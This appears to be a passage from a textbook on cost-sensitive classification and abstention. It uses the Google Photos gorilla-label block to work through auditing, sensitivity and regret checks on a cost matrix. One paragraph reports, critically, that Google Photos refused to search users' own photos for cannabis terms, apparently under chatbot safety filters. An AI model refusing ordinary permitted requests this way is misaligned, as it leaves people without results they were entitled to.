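Blocking the gorilla label slightly inconveniences each person who wants to find their zoo pictures, but there may be many such people. Suppose a million photos each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a person instead of a gorilla. Labelling them all would insult about 100 people. If each insult is as bad as 1,000 unlabelled photos, the insults together are as bad as 100,000 unlabelled photos, while the block leaves a million unlabelled. Refusing the label only on photos with a higher chance of showing a person would keep most of the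 benefit and avoid most of the harm.

Margaret Mitchell, who supported removing the label, gave The New York Times a reason to be stricter than this. When a product has billions of users, a glitch that affects one person in a billion will still come to light, and she thinks that one mistake can have "massive social ramifications". If so, the first insult to become public causes most of the harm. A cost matrix can't represent that, because it assigns the same cost to every repeat of an error. A company would still have to count the insults that never make the news.

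Blocks are also easy to extend to words with a weaker case for blocking. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that the app refused to search a user's own photos for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although the user said cannabis was legal where they lived. "Hemp" brought up the same pictures, and "beer" worked normally. Android Authority suspects Google was applying safety filters meant for a chatbot. It is hard to see what harm this prevents when people are searching their own albums, and they lose results they wanted, even if nobody at Google has estimated that loss.

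### Auditing the matrix

Someone should check whether an elicited matrix leads to sensible decisions before a service starts using it, and from time to time afterwards. Four checks cover most of what can go wrong.

The designer holds out some questions and tests whether the matrix predicts their answers. Some of these questions should use a different format from those used to build the matrix, since answers in the same format share the same bias. The designer should also check how well other matrices, such as another respondent's or one with equal costs, predict the same answers. A small sample leaves the matrix's accuracy uncertain. If it predicts 90 of 100 answers, its true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent.

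The designer should also finish adjusting the matrix before looking at the held-out answers. Gupta shows why with a wider range of costs for the help desk. With costs of 2 for a wrong route and 1.5 for human sorting, the threshold that did best on the tickets used to choose it did slightly worse on the test tickets than routing every ticket.

In a sensitivity analysis, the designer changes the uncertain costs and counts how many decisions change. Gupta tried 16 combinations, with the cost of human sorting between 0.5 and 2 and the cost of a wrong route between 2 and 20. In 14 of them, the chosen policy beat both routing everything and deferring everything, so the case for selective abstention didn't depend on the exact costs. The threshold did depend on them, rising from 39 to 79 percent when the cost of a wrong route rose from 2 to 20 and human sorting stayed at 1.

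For the photo service, the designer could rerun the decision rule on logged photos. Here is an invented example with 100,000 photos that the network thinks are gorillas, where the designer is unsure whether calling a person a gorilla costs 100 or 1,000:

| Network's probability of a person | Photos | Decision if the error costs 100 | Decision if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1% | 97,000 | print | print |
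| 0.1% to 1% | 2,000 | print | leave unlabelled |
| above 1% | 1,000 | leave unlabelled | leave unlabelled |

A tenfold disagreement about the cost affects only 2 percent of the photos.

**Regret on logged cases.** Although the true costs are unknown, the designer can calculate the regret, which is the extra expected cost of using one plausible matrix when another is correct. This measures how much the changed labels matter, which a count of them doesn't. Suppose the 2,000 disputed photos have an average 0.4 percent chance of showing a person. If the service assumes a cost of 100 and the true cost is 1,000, it prints labels with an expected cost of 4 each when leaving the photos unlabelled would have cost 1 each, for a total regret of 6,000. If it assumes 1,000 and the true cost is 100, it leaves the photos unlabelled at a cost of 1 each when labelling them would have had an expected cost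 of 0.4 each, for a total regret of 1,200. Unless the designer has good reason to think that 100 is much more likely, 1,000 is the safer figure.

These calculations rely on the network's probabilities, so reviewers should check a sample of the photos, including some that the service left unlabelled. An average probability of 0.4 percent implies about 8 people among the 2,000 photos. If the reviewers find 40, the real rate is 2 percent, and the service should have withheld the label at either cost. The main problem is then the network's probabilities, which more questions about costs won't fix.

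**Review of the costliest errors.** The most common mistake Gupta's model made was sending personnel requests to the hardware queue, which it did 191 times in the test. If every wrong route costs the same, the most common mistake is also the most expensive in total. With an elicited matrix, the designer should multiply each error's count by its cost to find the most expensive errors. Twelve insults at 1,000 each cost 12,000, more than 10,000 "statue" errors at 1 each. The designer should also check whether each of the highest costs in the matrix came from a respondent or a formula, even for errors that have never occurred.

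An insult that no one recognised will have a low recorded cost, so the reviewers should also read through the low-cost errors on photos of people. The reviewers should include people whom the labels might insult, and they should try the product as well. The New York Times reports that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident, and that the company fixed the problem before any customer saw it.
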